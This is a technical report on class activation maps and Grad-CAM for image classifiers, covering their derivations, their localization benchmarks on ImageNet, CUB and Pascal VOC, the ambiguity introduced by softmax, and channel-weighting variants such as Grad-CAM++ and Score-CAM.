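# Class activation maps as evidence that image classifiers locate the objects they name

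## What it means for a classifier to find an object

A class activation map is a heatmap that shows how strongly an image classifier responds to each region of a picture for a given class. In a picture of a duck, the bright area of the "duck" map often falls on the duck. This is surprising because such classifiers learn from labels that name what each training image contains but don't give its location. Since 2015, researchers have used the maps to explain classifiers' answers and to locate objects without paying people to outline them. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) describes class activation maps and their variants as the most widely used mechanism for weak localization, but lists partial coverage and coarse resolution among their faults.

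A class activation map may be bright over the duck in an image. Whether this means the classifier found the duck depends on how the classifier works and on what "found" means.

### From pixels to a class score

The classifiers in this report are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products, and then sets negative sums to zero. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, which are large where the image resembles the pattern in the filter's weights. Stacked together, these grids form the layer's feature map. Each grid is a channel, and each position on a grid is a cell. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns.

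The grids also shrink as they pass through the network. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has 55×55 cells in each channel after its first layer. According to Bency, Kwon and colleagues (2016) in *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps*, its last feature map has 256 channels of 6×6 cells, and that of VGG-16, a deeper network, has 512 channels of 7×7. The smaller grids keep the layout of the image, so the top-left cell draws on the top-left part of the picture. The region that can influence a cell is called its receptive field.

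The remaining layers turn the last feature map into one number per class, the class score. In AlexNet and VGG-16, these layers are fully connected, so every output depends on every cell. Other networks use global average pooling (GAP), which averages the cells in each channel, and compute each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. The original class activation map (CAM) applies the same weights to the cells before averaging.

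A function called softmax converts class scores into probabilities. If S_c is the score of class c, its probability is

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a picture scores 5 for "duck", 3 for "goose" and 1 for "canoe", and no other classes exist. Softmax gives "duck" about 87% and "goose" about 12%. Only the differences between scores matter, so a class can lose part of its score and still win.

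Training on image-level labels means showing the network many images, each with a label such as "duck", and adjusting the weights to reduce a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The penalty has no term for the object's position. The network can reduce it by using any feature that regularly appears with the label, such as a duck's bill or the lake the duck sits on.

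### Boxes, masks and the localization task

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of annotation. Image-level annotation records whether a class is present in the image. Object-level annotation also records the object's location with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its visible parts. A mask is more precise because it marks only the object's own pixels, leaving out, for example, the water in the corners of a duck's bounding box.

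The usual measure of agreement between a predicted region A and a true region B is intersection over union:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

Intersection over union runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and the usual threshold for a correct location is 0.5. The measure is strict for small objects. In an example from Russakovsky and colleagues, a 20×20-pixel box that encloses a 10×10-pixel object scores 100/400, or 0.25, and fails.

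*OverFeat* (2013), an early system for several vision tasks, treats classification, localization and detection as successive steps. Classification names the main object. Localization also puts a box around it. Detection requires a box around each object, of which there may be any number or none, and penalizes false alarms. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, and instance segmentation also separates objects of the same class. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge added localization in 2011 to test whether algorithms learn "the appearance of the target object itself rather than its image context", so they evidently did not regard a correct name as proof of that.

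Entrants in that contest could train on boxes, but methods for weakly supervised object localization (WSOL) train only on a label Y for each whole image. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) defines the task for images that contain an object of a single class. The true answer is a mask T, with T_ij = 1 where pixel (i, j) belongs to the object and 0 elsewhere. The method gives each pixel a score s_ij and counts the pixel as part of the object if s_ij reaches a threshold τ. A class activation map, enlarged to the size of the image, can be used directly as s.

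Three datasets recur in this work:

- **ImageNet**, in the version used for the challenge, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images with one label each, and boxes for all 50,000 validation images.
- **CUB-200-2011**, which Caltech (2011) distributes, has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, each with one box and 15 part locations.
- **OpenImages** has about 9 million images, and Google's *Overview of Open Images V7* counts masks for 2.8 million objects in 350 classes; Choe and colleagues cut a subset of 100 classes from it for WSOL.

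### Signs of position before CAM

The idea that a classifier might carry information about position predates CAM. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained an AlexNet-style network on 2.4 million images of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. The labels named only scenes. The researchers then took correctly classified images in which people had outlined every object, and repeatedly deleted the outlined segment whose removal lowered the score least, until the network misclassified the scene. In bedrooms, the bed remained at the end in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96%.

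Zhou and colleagues also asked paid workers to name the common theme in the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each channel of the last pooled layer. The theme was an object for 141 of the 256 channels. The number of channels with a given object as their theme correlated more strongly with how useful that object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). The researchers concluded that object detectors emerge without object labels, and that one pass through the network can both recognize a scene and localize the objects in it.

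"Detector" may be too strong a word. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) objected that the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly reveal little about how it responds to all the others. One unit in a fully connected layer of AlexNet looked like a monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of its top 60 images were monarchs. But its activation was zero for 72 of the 1,241 correctly classified monarch images they tested. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from the rest, over 99% of the images above it showed something else, partly because monarchs made up fewer than one in 500 of the 721,536 images. The result is still evidence against treating any single unit as a detector, but it is weaker evidence against class activation maps, which combine hundreds of channels, none of which has to be reliable alone.

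Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, measured location directly. They ran a network across each image as a sliding window, which produced a grid of scores for each class, and used the highest score in each grid as that class's score for the whole image. They trained the last layers using only lists of the objects in each image, without their positions. At test time, they took the position of the highest score as the predicted location and counted it as correct if it fell inside a ground-truth bounding box for that class, with a tolerance of 18 pixels.

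On Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset of 20 everyday classes, the network reached a mean average precision of 74.5 out of 100. The score also depends on whether the network correctly judges that the object is present. R-CNN, a detector trained on boxes, reached 74.8 when the researchers reduced its output to the centre of its best box. Always guessing the centre of the image, with the network's own class scores, gave 50.9. On the more cluttered COCO dataset, the network scored 41.2 and the centre guess 19.1. The peak therefore carried information about position, although on Pascal VOC the centre guess alone could earn a good part of the score.

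The method was less successful at finding an object's extent. When Oquab and colleagues extended it to predict whole boxes, it scored only 11.7 at an IoU of 0.5 and 43.5 at the very lenient 0.1. They suggested that this was because the network concentrated on distinctive parts, such as an aeroplane's propeller, and because training selected the best-scoring position in each image but not the best-scoring scale. They also warned that the peak is not guaranteed to lie on the object, but hoped that mistaken peaks would be inconsistent across the dataset and roughly cancel out in training. That hope is reasonable for random clutter, but mistaken peaks would not cancel out if they fell on a background that always appears with the object.

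*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) also takes it as established that classifiers trained on image-level labels can coarsely localize objects, and adds that evaluating this ability reliably is not trivial.

### Four claims about one duck

When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a duck on a lake "duck", people use the class activation map for that label to support at least four claims: that the classifier responded to something in the highlighted region, that the map peaks on the duck, that the map covers the whole duck, and that the classifier's decision depends on the duck.

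If the brightest cell lies over the ripples beside the duck, the classifier may well have responded to the ripples, but the peak is not on the duck.

If the peak is instead on the duck's head, a point-based test like that of Oquab and colleagues would count this as a success because the location is right. But if the duck's box measures 160×100 pixels and the bright region fills only a 40×40 square around the head, the IoU is 1,600/16,000, or 0.1, because the region covers far too little of the box.

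A map can also cover the whole bird even when the decision doesn't depend on it. Suppose the duck in the earlier example, with scores of 5 for "duck", 3 for "goose" and 1 for "canoe", is painted over with more lake. If the "duck" score drops to 4 and the others stay the same, the classifier still answers "duck", now with a probability of about 71%. The bird contributed to the score, but the water was enough to produce the same answer. Oquab and colleagues found a similar case on COCO, where their network was good at reporting baseball bats (an average precision of 78.4) but poor at locating them. They inferred that it relied mainly on context, since a baseball field is a strong sign that a bat is present.

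These claims do not form a hierarchy in which the stronger ones include the weaker. If a decision depends entirely on the duck's head, the claim about dependence is true and the claim about extent is false. The claims are still easy to confuse. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), in which Bolei Zhou's group introduced CAM, defines a map as indicating "the discriminative image regions used by the CNN to identify that category", which is a claim about what the classifier used. However, the paper's main quantitative test compared boxes drawn from the maps with boxes drawn by people, which measures extent.

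### The inference in five premises

To get from "the map falls on the duck" to "the classifier found the duck", one needs the following premises.

1. **The map marks what the classifier used.** A map is one way of combining channels into a picture. If it lights up regions that added nothing to the score, its position is no guide to the classifier's reasons.
2. **A place on the map is a place in the image.** On a 7×7 grid over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell colours a square 32 pixels across. The cell's receptive field can be much larger, so a bright square on the duck may owe its value to something next to the duck.
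3. **What the classifier used belongs to the object.** Choe and colleagues use ducks to show how this can fail: water may be better evidence for the label than the duck's own feet.
4. **For claims about extent, the classifier used the whole object.** Training rewards telling classes apart, and a head may be enough for that.
5. **The measured agreement with boxes does not come from the scoring procedure.** Bency and colleagues note that objects in datasets like ImageNet typically sit in the middle of the picture, which favours any method that points there. The problem is not confined to photographs of animals. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) finds that a large part of a localization score averaged over classes is positional, and that for one class a fixed box is enough.

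Not everyone who uses a map needs all five. Someone who wants cheap boxes for a new dataset doesn't need to care about the classifier's reasons, as long as the boxes are good and the score used to judge them is sound. A radiologist who wants to know whether a model recognized an effusion from the fluid itself, rather than from some other mark on the film, can accept a rough outline. But the map has to mark what the model used, in the right place, and what the model used has to be the fluid.

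## How CAM and Grad-CAM are computed, and the first evidence for them

Whether a map marks what the classifier used depends first on how the map is computed. CAM breaks down the class score exactly, because the cells of its map average to that score. Grad-CAM gives the same map in networks where CAM works, and extends the method to other networks, where it is an approximation.

### The class score as an average over cells

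CAM applies to networks in which only GAP and one linear layer come after the last convolutional layer. Write A^k_ij for the value of channel k at the cell in row i and column j, and Z for the number of cells in a channel. The average of channel k is then

F_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij,

and the class score is

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k.

The weight w_k^c determines how much channel k counts for or against class c. Putting the first formula into the second gives a double sum, over channels and over cells. The order of the two sums doesn't affect the result, so the sum over cells can go on the outside:

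S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M_c(i, j), where M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij.

The grid M_c is the class activation map. It uses the network's weights, so it needs no extra training, and its cells account for the whole class score. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* writes the pooling as a sum, which only multiplies everything by Z. It also sets the bias, a constant that many networks add to each class score, to zero, which Bolei Zhou's group found had little or no effect on accuracy.

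For example, suppose a grid has 2×2 cells and two channels. Channel 1, which might respond to bills, has a 4 in the top-left cell. Channel 2, which might respond to feathers, has a 2 in the top-right and bottom-left cells. All other values are 0, so both channels average 1. If the duck weights are 1.0 and 0.5, the duck score is 1.0×1 + 0.5×1 = 1.5. The duck map has a 4 in the top-left cell, a 1 in the top-right and bottom-left cells, and a 0 in the bottom-right cell. Its average is 6/4 = 1.5, the same as the duck score, and the top-left cell contributes two-thirds of it.

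All classes share the same channels, so an image's maps differ between classes only because the weights differ. In a photograph of a domed building, Zhou's group found that the "dome" map highlighted the round upper part and the "palace" map highlighted the flat lower part.

### What softmax leaves open

The cells of a CAM account for a class score, but the classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same vector u to the weights of every class changes every class score by the same amount, Σ_k u_k F_k, so softmax gives the same probabilities as before for every image. Each CAM, however, changes by Σ_k u_k A^k.

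In the example, give "goose" the weights 0.2 and 0.4, and let u be (−0.5, 0.5).

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average (class score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck map before | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Duck map after | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Goose map before | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Goose map after | −1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Duck minus goose, before and after | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |

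The two channels happen to have equal averages in this image, so even the class scores stay the same, but the duck map has lost its peak. Adding (−1, 1) instead would give duck weights of 0 and 1.5, and the top-left cell of the duck map would fall to 0. If the duck's head lies in that cell, the first network seems to rely mainly on the head and the last one seems not to use it, although the two networks classify every possible image identically.

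Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, state the general result that adding the same grid of numbers to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their theorem concerns HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient and matches CAM, up to scale, when GAP and one linear layer follow the channels. If only that layer's weights change, the added grid must be a combination of the existing channels. In the example, no choice of u can change the bottom-right cell, where both channels are 0. Real networks allow a much wider range of grids. Those that Zhou's group built had 1,024 channels on a grid of at most 196 cells.

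In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) had already made the same argument about gradients with respect to the image's pixels. They concluded that the score of a single class and its gradients are "meaningless on their own", and asked why such gradients still look sensible in practice.

Training partly determines which of the equivalent sets of class activation maps a network arrives at. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c)F, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and F is the vector of channel averages. The probabilities and the values y_c each add up to 1, so the gradients cancel when added over all classes, and plain gradient descent never changes the average of the class weight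 vectors. If training starts from small random weights, this average stays close to zero, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls it closer still. Training therefore tends to produce the set in which the maps of all classes average to about zero. That is a reasonable choice, but nothing in the images or the labels favours it.

The difference between two classes' maps doesn't depend on this choice, as the last row of the table shows. Setpal and Liu prove that the differences between one class's map and those of all its rivals determine the class's probability exactly, and they propose using these difference maps instead of single maps. They point out that a yes-or-no classifier with a single output doesn't have the problem. But a difference map has a narrower meaning. The duck-minus-goose map shows what favoured "duck" over "goose", and evidence that supports both equally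 cancels out, even if it comes from the duck's own body.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) make a weaker version of the point in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*. They note that adding a constant to the class scores changes the map but not the classifier. As they say, rescaling each map so that its lowest cell is 0 and its highest is 1 fixes this. But the two duck maps in the example still differ after rescaling, when one becomes 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and the other 1, 1, 1, 0. Kim and colleagues also object to CAM because a cell with the value 0 after rescaling can still affect the answer, and because the values in the map don't add up to the predicted probability.

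Their alternative, class activation latent mapping (CALM), changes the classifier itself. One branch of the network estimates the probability p(z|x) that the cue for recognizing image x lies in cell z. The other estimates p(y|x, z), the probability of class y if the cue lies there. The classifier's answer is

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z|x),

and the map for class y shows the separate terms of this sum. Softmax acts within each cell, before the sum, so adding the same amount to every class's score in a cell has no effect on the map.

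To test the maps, Kim and colleagues took 191 pairs of bird species from CUB that differ in at most three annotated body parts. The difference between the maps of the two species should fall on those parts. CALM reached a mean average precision of 34.3 with the better of two training methods and 27.3 with the other, against 29.6 for CAM. With the better method, classification accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.4% on ImageNet but rose slightly on the birds. This version of CALM marked the differing parts better than CAM but covered the whole bird less well, scoring 52.5 against 61.1 on a localization benchmark. Adding together its maps for all 200 species raised its score to 65.4.

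### Average pooling against max pooling

Oquab and colleagues had used the highest value in each class's grid as the class score. Zhou's group argued that averaging the grid instead should show more of the object. With max pooling, the score depends on one cell, so once the network has found the duck's head, responding to the wings as well doesn't raise the score. A response to the wings does raise an average, because every cell counts and low ones lower the score.

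By this argument, average pooling rewards a broad response, but it doesn't require one. A map with a 6 in one cell and 0 in the other three averages 1.5, the same as the duck map above. If one part of the object produces a strong enough response, the network can reach a high score from that part alone.

To test the idea, the researchers trained GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, with each kind of pooling and measured top-5 localization error on ImageNet. For each image, a method makes five guesses, each a class and a box, and the image counts as an error if no guess has both the right class and a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The error was 43.00% with average pooling and 45.26% with max pooling.

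Part of that gap comes from classification, since the max-pooling network also misclassified slightly more images (13.9% top-5 error against 13.2%). Among images where one of the five guesses was correct, the average-pooling network located the object in about 66% of cases and the max-pooling network in about 64%. The result agrees with the argument, but the effect is small and comes from a single architecture.

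Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Seed, Expand and Constrain*, found a larger effect in segmentation networks trained on image-level labels, where max pooling produced regions that were too small and average pooling produced regions that were too large. A likely reason for the difference is that their networks pool probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so one high-scoring cell can't make up for many low ones. As a compromise, they sorted the cells from highest to lowest and gave each one a slightly smaller weight than the one before.

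### The first boxes drawn from CAM

To use CAM on well-known networks, Zhou's group removed the layers after a late convolutional layer and added a new convolutional layer, GAP and a linear layer. They then continued training on ImageNet's labels. Removing layers left a finer grid, of 14×14 cells in GoogLeNet and VGG. Top-1 classification error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, rose from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

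To turn each map into a box, the researchers kept the areas above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a bounding box around the largest connected one. The modified GoogLeNet had the lowest localization error of the networks they tried, at 43.00%. The original GoogLeNet, which has a grid of 7×7 cells, had an error of 49.34% even though it was the better classifier. This was early evidence that naming an object well and locating it well are partly separate abilities.

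The best-known result in the paper comes from the ImageNet test set:

| Method | Training labels | Top-5 localization error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet with CAM | Image-level | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet with CAM and a rule for choosing boxes | Image-level | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Boxes | 34.2% |
| OverFeat | Boxes | 29.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Boxes | 26.7% |

Zhou's group compared their 37.1% localization error with the 34.2% of AlexNet trained on bounding boxes, and called the results surprisingly close. That closeness was surprising in 2015 for a method trained only on image labels, but the method also used a newer network than AlexNet. When both methods use GoogLeNet, the gap is 10.4 points, and the group said there was still a long way to go.

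The 37.1% also depends on the rule for choosing boxes. The researchers submitted a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes, which gave them two chances to get the size right, and a loose box for the third, instead of one box for each of five classes. They adopted this rule because it helped on the validation images, which have annotated boxes, so box annotations had a slight influence on the method. Without the rule, the gap to the supervised GoogLeNet is 16.2 points.

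On the bird photographs of CUB, the boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 in 41.0% of images, against a chance rate of 5.5%. Without retraining the network on birds, the researchers fed its pooled channels to a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns one weight per channel, and used those weights to draw the maps. The channels therefore held usable information about position for a task the network hadn't been trained on. The same procedure on photographs of people brushing their teeth gave maps that fell on the toothbrush. Chance is an easy baseline to beat when the bird is usually near the middle of the photograph, and later researchers used harder baselines.

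Cropping images to the predicted bird boxes also improved classification. Accuracy was 63.0% on whole images, 67.8% on images cropped to the predicted boxes and 70.5% on images cropped to the annotated boxes. The predicted boxes therefore gave nearly two-thirds of the improvement that the annotated boxes gave. This suggests that many boxes that failed the IoU test still contained the parts of the bird that mattered for identifying it.

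### Grad-CAM step by step

CAM's main practical drawback was the need to modify and retrain the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by taking the channel weights from gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score changes when the value in that cell rises slightly and all other cells stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can supply it for every cell in one pass. Grad-CAM then works as follows for a class c:

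1. Run the image through the network. Keep the channels A^k of the last convolutional layer and the class score S_c, before softmax.
2. Compute the gradient ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij for every cell of every channel.
3. Average the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel: α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results: Σ_k α_k^c A^k.
5. Apply ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero.
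6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, filling in values between neighbouring cells by interpolation.

The method works on VGG-16 and AlexNet as they are. It also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about images, because S_c can be any differentiable output.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight α_k^c as a partial linearization of the later layers, meaning that Grad-CAM treats everything after the channels as a single linear layer for a given image. When the later layers aren't linear, the gradients within a channel can differ from cell to cell. The averaging in step 3 discards those differences, which can brighten areas that didn't contribute to the score.

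Step 5 applies a ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. In an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues report that removing the ReLU raised top-1 localization error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. The size of the effect probably depends on how they rescaled the maps, since a threshold set at a fraction of the maximum would exclude negative cells anyway.

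In the same appendix, the researchers replaced each gradient with its absolute value, and localization error fell slightly, to 58.19%. With absolute values, a channel that lowers the duck score counts as much as one that raises it, so the map represents the evidence for "duck" less accurately, yet it gave better boxes. The researchers kept the original version because its maps looked better. They also noted that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test hardly penalizes a map for marking the wrong object.

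### Why Grad-CAM reduces to CAM

When GAP and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, the class score is

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij.

Each value A^k_ij appears exactly once in this sum, multiplied by w_k^c/Z, so the gradient with respect to every cell of channel k is w_k^c/Z. The average of Z equal numbers is that same number, which means α_k^c = w_k^c/Z. The Grad-CAM map is therefore

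ReLU(Σ_k (w_k^c/Z) A^k) = (1/Z) ReLU(M_c).

This is the CAM divided by the number of cells, Z, with negative cells set to zero. The factor 1/Z is the same for every cell, so dividing the map by its maximum removes it. In the duck example, the gradients are 0.25 in channel 1 and 0.125 in channel 2, and the Grad-CAM map is 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0, which is a quarter of the CAM. For such networks, everything that is true of CAM's positive cells is also true of Grad-CAM's.

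The ambiguity left by softmax affects Grad-CAM in other networks too. Lerma and Lucas demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), using VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They summed the top-left cell across all channels of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten, and added the result to every class score. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for any image, but its Grad-CAM maps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all moved to the top-left corner of the picture.

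Lerma and Lucas built this network to make a point, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything like it, though they think the problem could arise unintentionally. They also suggest that someone could tamper with a published model in this way to undermine confidence in it, and that users would struggle to notice because the outputs stay the same.

When Lerma and Lucas took the gradients from the probability instead of the class score, the maps didn't move. The formula for that gradient shows why:

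∂p_c/∂A^k_ij = p_c Σ_m p_m (∂S_c/∂A^k_ij − ∂S_m/∂A^k_ij),

where m runs over all classes. Anything added to every class score cancels in the brackets. What remains is a comparison with the other classes in which the likeliest rivals count most.

Which output a map should explain is partly a matter of interpretation. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) accepts that the class scores could be seen as the network's real output and the probabilities as a convenient way to display them. But the network would then have to be trained with a loss on the scores themselves to be consistent, and the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) keeps the class score but subtracts a summary of the other classes' scores, such as their mean or maximum, before taking gradients. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025)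 reimplemented a similar method and concluded that starting from the softmax output ties the explanation more closely to the prediction, although some methods need changes, such as removing their ReLU. The early localization results for Grad-CAM all predate this discussion.

### Boxes, points and seeds from Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes as Zhou's group did, but with a threshold of 15% of the maximum instead of 20%. They compared Grad-CAM with CAM and two other methods. One, listed below as "pixel gradients", traces gradients all the way back to the pixels. The other, c-MWP, passes a probability backwards through the network from the chosen class and subtracts the evidence for other classes. The errors are percentages on the ImageNet validation set.

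| Network | Method | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error | Top-5 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Pixel gradients | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 | 10.89 |
| VGG-16 | c-MWP | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 | 10.89 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 | 10.89 |
| VGG-16, modified for CAM | CAM | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 | 12.20 |
| AlexNet | c-MWP | 92.6 | 89.2 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
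| AlexNet | Grad-CAM | 68.3 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
| GoogLeNet | Grad-CAM | 60.09 | 49.34 | 31.9 | 11.3 |
| GoogLeNet | CAM | 60.09 | 49.34 | 31.9 | 11.3 |

Grad-CAM clearly beats pixel gradients and c-MWP on the same network. Compared with CAM on VGG-16, it has a lower top-1 error but a higher top-5 error. Its top-1 error is lower because a localization guess needs the right class as well as a good box, and the classification columns show that the unmodified VGG-16 used by Grad-CAM classified more images correctly. Among images whose first guess had the right class, Grad-CAM produced an acceptable box in about 62% and CAM in about 64%.

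The two GoogLeNet rows are identical, as they should be for a network that ends in GAP and one linear layer. They also match, to the second decimal, the numbers Zhou's group had published for GoogLeNet with a different threshold. These rows may therefore be the older numbers, reused on the basis of the proof, rather than a separate measurement.

Boxes test both the size and the position of the bright area. The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues devised to evaluate c-MWP, tests only the position of the peak. A method maps a class known to be in the image and scores a hit if the map's highest point lies on an object of that class. Selvaraju and colleagues objected that this doesn't test whether a method produces confident maps for objects that aren't there. In their version, a method maps the network's top five predicted classes and may reject any class whose map has a low maximum. Correctly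 rejecting an absent class also counts as a hit. With a GoogLeNet fine-tuned on COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% in this version and c-MWP scored 60.30%.

The first figure counts correct rejections of absent classes as well as peaks that fall on the object. If only two of the five most likely classes are in the picture, a method that rejects the other three gets three hits out of five without locating any object. The modified game's totals don't show how much pointing and rejection each contributed. The ten-point lead may come largely from rejection, since Selvaraju and colleagues observed that c-MWP highlights arbitrary regions for classes that the network predicts wrongly. The earlier experiment by Oquab and colleagues is easier to interpret as evidence about peaks alone, even though it also depended on classification.

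In the third test, Kolesnikov and Lampert used the maps to train a semantic segmentation network with three penalties. The first applies when the network misses the "seeds", which are small areas where a class activation map has high values. The second pushes the predicted regions towards a plausible size, and the third pushes their edges towards visible boundaries in the image. Kolesnikov and Lampert thought that classifiers give reliable cues to an object's location but fail to predict its exact extent, so they applied the first penalty only within the seeds.

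Kolesnikov and Lampert took their seeds from CAM. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps from a standard VGG-16 instead, the IoU on Pascal VOC 2012 rose from 44.6 to 49.6. This is good evidence that the maps contain useful information about position, since Selvaraju and colleagues report that the method fails to locate objects correctly without good seeds. It is weaker evidence that Grad-CAM is better than CAM, because the seeds came from different networks. It doesn't show that either map covers whole objects, since the other two penalties are meant to fill in what the seeds leave out.

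Selvaraju and colleagues describe cases where segmentation based on Grad-CAM maps sometimes failed. In one, the segmentation of two people included only their faces. The researchers suggest that the map marked only the faces because they were the most discriminative parts. In another, the method missed some bicycles, perhaps because their frames were too thin for a 14×14 grid.

### The four claims after these results

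The best-supported claim is that the classifier responded to something in the highlighted region. For CAM, this follows from the derivation if "responded" means that those cells raised the class score. Whether they also raised the class's probability depends on the other classes' maps. For Grad-CAM on networks such as VGG-16, the claim depends on the linear approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the maps and the effect of covering parts of the image.

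There is also good, though less direct, evidence that the map tends to peak on the object. A box with an IoU of 0.5 has at least half its area inside the annotated box, so the bright region was mostly in the right place in every image that passed. The segmentation results also support this.

The map covers the whole object in some images but not in many others. The bird boxes failed in 59% of images, even though a box could pass while covering only half of the bird's true box. On ImageNet, even when one of the network's five guesses named the object correctly, about a third of images had no acceptable box.

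None of these localization tests measured whether the decision depends on the object. They compared maps with annotations without altering the image, so a classifier that needed the lake as well as the duck could have passed them all. A demonstration by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that a map can fall on an object even when the network gives that object almost no probability. They imperceptibly altered a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10^−20. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still fell on the dog and the cat, which the researchers presented as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust.

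## Why variants of the map disagree about which regions matter

Grad-CAM weights the channels by averaged gradients, and researchers have since proposed many other ways to weight them. *MetaCAM* (2023) groups 11 variants by how they compute their weights. These variants can produce maps that peak in different places for the same classifier, image and class. If the maps contradict each other, they can't all mark what the classifier used.

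### Six ways to weight the channels

Nearly all variants have the general form given in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021):

M_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

The weight α_k can be one number for the whole channel or a separate number for each cell. In the table, g^k_ij is the gradient ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.

| Variant | Weight of channel k | Question it answers | Cost per image |
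|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Σ_ij a^k_ij ReLU(g^k_ij), where a^k_ij = 1/(2 + g^k_ij Σ_ab A^k_ab) | How sensitive is the score to the channel, counting only cells where a rise would help? | One forward and one backward pass |
| XGrad-CAM | Σ_ij A^k_ij g^k_ij / Σ_ij A^k_ij | How sensitive is the score to the channel where the channel is active? | One forward and one backward pass |
| LayerCAM | ReLU(g^k_ij), separately for each cell | Which active cells would raise the score if they rose further? | One forward and one backward pass |
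| Ablation-CAM | (S_c − S_c without channel k) / Σ_ij A^k_ij | How far does the score fall without the channel? | One pass through the later layers per channel |
| Score-CAM | Softmax, over all channels, of the score of the image masked by channel k | How well does the image score if only the area marked by the channel stays visible? | One full forward pass per channel |
| Eigen-CAM | v_k, from the first singular vector of the feature map | Which pattern dominates the feature map? | One forward pass and a matrix decomposition |

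Grad-CAM++ gives each cell its own coefficient a^k_ij so that the map can mark several objects of the same class. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in the derivation of these coefficients. The derivation has only one equation per class and far more unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions, and it treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. The coefficients also have little effect in practice. When Lerma and Lucas ran VGG-16 on 10,000 images, most of the coefficients were close to 1/2, because the second term in their denominator is usually small compared with 2. A constant factor disappears when the map is rescaled, so Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero. Lerma and Lucas also found software that discards negative gradients but still calls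 the method Grad-CAM, so two people who both report "Grad-CAM" maps may have used different methods.

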